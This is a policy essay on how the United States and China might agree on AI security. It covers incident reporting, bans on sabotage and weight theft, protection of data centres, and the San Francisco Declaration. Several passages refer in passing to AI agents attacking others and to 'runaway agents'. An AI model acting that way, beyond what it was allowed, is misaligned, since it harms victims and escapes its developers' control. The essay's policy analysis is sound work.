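A government cannot warn its rival about an accident that its own companies have kept secret. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the Spanish version of a Project Syndicate essay, that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled. In September, six technology companies promised in a White House accord to find and fix security problems, but the accord does not require them to tell a regulator and sets no deadline for doing so. A new body, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing ways to report incidents but cannot make companies use them.

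The American testing centre also has little money. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

China's government has more power over its companies but divides AI oversight among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes, which have no right to inspect a company's records. In the Saturday example, Chinese officials could demand the evidence but might struggle to interpret it. American officials might understand it but would have no power to demand it.

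An American company would also have reasons to delay reporting an attack. California is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and another developer's lawyers might advise it to say nothing until it was certain its agent had attacked someone. A reporting law could require companies to tell the government within a day of suspecting such an attack, and limit the use of that early report in court. The government could then remove technical secrets before passing anything to China.

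### Four promises a pact could include

Notification would only help governments understand an attack after it had begun. A pact against hostile intervention would also have to restrain deliberate attacks, and many specialists think such a pact is too ambitious for now. In an AFP article published by The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two sides start by sharing information regularly and discuss red lines only after they have built some trust. But some promises would be much easier to keep than others, so the governments need not wait until they can agree on all of them.

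| Promise | Could the other side detect a breach? | Temptation to cheat | Conflict with intelligence work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage of AI projects | Usually if open, often not if covert | High when a rival seems close to a decisive lead | Moderate, because spies and saboteurs use the same access |
| No theft of model weights | Sometimes, from a large transfer or a copied product | High for whoever is behind | Severe |
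| No attacks on listed data centres | Almost always for a physical attack, less reliably for hacking | Low outside a serious crisis | Slight, though the list could help an enemy choose targets |
| Prompt notice of accidents | Only if the victim traces the attack | Moderate, to avoid embarrassment | Slight, though notices may reveal methods |

A ban on sabotage could avoid one weakness of the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking, which applied only if the thief had a commercial purpose. The pact could forbid any unauthorised change to a rival's model, data, code or equipment, whatever the reason. An agency that only read files would not break this rule, but a victim that found an intruder could not tell whether the intruder was there to read files or was waiting for an order to destroy them. The pact might therefore also forbid leaving destructive software on a rival's systems, although an intruder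 with administrator access may be able to delete files without it.

The governments would also have to decide what else counts as sabotage. An American developer that gives suspected distillers worse answers is tampering with its own product, so the pact should probably allow this. China might argue that export controls also damage its AI projects, but the United States would be very unlikely to sign a pact that banned them. Because investigators would miss many covert attacks, the penalty for those they traced would have to be several times what an attacker stood to gain, as the calculation for two developers showed.

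A ban on stealing weights would be harder to agree on. It would mainly protect the country with the better models, and China already publishes the weights of many of its own. Each government also wants to know whether the other's models could design weapons or break into its networks, and the surest way to find out is to obtain a copy. An exception for theft for defence purposes would leave the same gap as the 2015 pledge.

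A narrower rule against theft by criminals and terrorists has better prospects. After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two countries would discuss a protocol to keep powerful models away from such groups. Each government could promise to tell the other when someone had stolen dangerous weights, and to stop its own companies from using the stolen copy. The second promise would be hard to check, because a company can train a new model on the copy's outputs.

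A pact could protect listed data centres, as the India–Pakistan agreement does for nuclear sites, but a data centre can serve many purposes at once. A government might put military computers in a protected building, which would give its rival a good reason to break the promise in a war. Negotiators would also have to decide how to treat chips in other countries, since Chinese developers have rented computing power abroad. A rule that protected every site used by a Chinese company could cover data centres owned by Americans. It would be simpler for each country to list only sites on its own territory. Even so, anyone relying on the threats behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would object to protecting the most important targets.

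A promise to give notice of accidents requires the least of either side, but a government may still prefer to keep quiet. Suppose that admitting an accident does it 10 units of harm, through embarrassment and compensation, while being caught hiding one does 40, because the victim then assumes that the attack was deliberate. The government does better on average by staying silent if the chance of being caught is below 25 per cent. If the victim punishes admissions too, and so raises the harm from admitting to 20, that threshold rises to 50 per cent. Victims should therefore be lenient when they receive prompt notice. A state could abuse this by describing deliberate attacks as accidents, so leniency should depend on the developer fixing the fault and not having the same accident again.

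Some of this overlaps with existing rules. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations, including Americans and Chinese, agreed on 11 norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Two of them are that a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, and that it should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for wrongful cyber-attacks. The second could apply to runaway agents, since a government that knew about them would be expected to act. But the norms are voluntary, nobody inspects compliance, and they do not prohibit ordinary spying. Each state also decides for itself what counts as critical infrastructure, and a private company's training cluster may not qualify.

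### A pact that permits sabotage

Some proposals would use attacks on AI projects to enforce an agreement. In a 2023 article in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement went ahead, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

The argument for this is that one forbidden project could cause a global catastrophe or make its owner impossible to punish. Sanctions might then come too late, whereas destroying the data centre would stop the work. The arrangement also improves on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction because governments would agree on the limit beforehand, and inspections in member countries would give them better evidence than spying alone. They could choose a limit that outsiders can see, such as the number of advanced chips in one building. MIRI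 points out that the idea still assumes there is some level of AI progress that other countries can detect and stop in time.

A country that never joined has not consented to the inspections or the penalty. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, which the United States and China can each veto. Bombing either of them would also risk nuclear war. The members would probably use the threat mostly against weaker countries, although the two strongest are the most likely to build the forbidden AI.

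Governments could also use the rule as a pretext. A state that had fallen behind might justify destroying a competitor's equipment by accusing it of training a forbidden model. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 after claiming that it had banned weapons, and later searches found no stockpiles. A large data centre is easier to find than a hidden weapon, but outsiders cannot see what its chips are doing. The members could require independent confirmation and give the accused time to shut down. But if the forbidden project needed three more months and these steps took four, the penalty would come too late.

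Inspections would make false accusations less likely but would also expose secrets. Inspectors who measure only electricity use may not be able to tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, but inspectors who examine the software learn things that would help a competitor or a saboteur. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A state that expected such spying would have a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out, but its rivals might treat the refusal as a sign of guilt. That misunderstanding is much more dangerous when there is a threat of an airstrike.

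### Agreements between companies

AI developers could make some promises without waiting for a treaty. According to Reuters reporting relayed by Stan, the United States proposed before the September summit that AI companies in both countries should "police themselves" and share information that would help stop AI-linked cyber-attacks. Companies could promise to warn victims quickly, keep records of what their agents did and answer one another's questions. These promises would be more useful than a promise not to hack one another, which would add little because hacking is already a crime. American developers could also reduce what a saboteur gains by lending computing power to a competitor whose training run was ruined.

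Competition law limits what AI companies can agree to. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break antitrust rules. An agreement to delay new models or pause training would be much riskier legally, even if the aim was safety, because competitors would be jointly restricting what customers could buy. Governments could grant an exemption, but they would have to make sure companies did not use it to keep prices high or shut out new competitors.

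No company can make promises for its country's intelligence services. An American developer has no authority over what the NSA does to a Chinese developer. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to help with state intelligence work, so a Chinese developer could not credibly promise to refuse.

### An agreement that leaves the rival out

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement on AI security that did not include China. The other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to strengthen technology supply chains. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full declaration and the State Department's announcement.

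The ten governments describe two things they want to protect together. The first is sensitive technology, including software and knowledge, whose theft would give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage. This seems broad enough to cover model weights and training methods. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy supplies and communications networks, whose disruption or hostile control would cause serious harm. The definitions therefore cover both espionage and sabotage.

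The signatories could agree on this partly because they promised so little. The declaration contains no penalties or inspections, and does not oblige any government to help a particular victim. It leaves most of the practical work to five proposed working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. These could warn members about new methods of attack and agree on common protection for data centres, which would help if thieves would otherwise target the worst-protected country. Taiwan did not sign, despite its importance to the chip supply. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

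The declaration places no limits on what its members may do to Chinese projects, and China has promised nothing in return. According to VOA, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed closed, exclusive groups in AI. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese commentary in Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. The United States can cooperate with its allies and still talk to China, and better defences might reduce the temptation to steal. But if the allies use the new working groups to tighten chip controls, China may see the whole effort as an attempt to hold back its AI industry and have less reason to respond when the United States contacts it.
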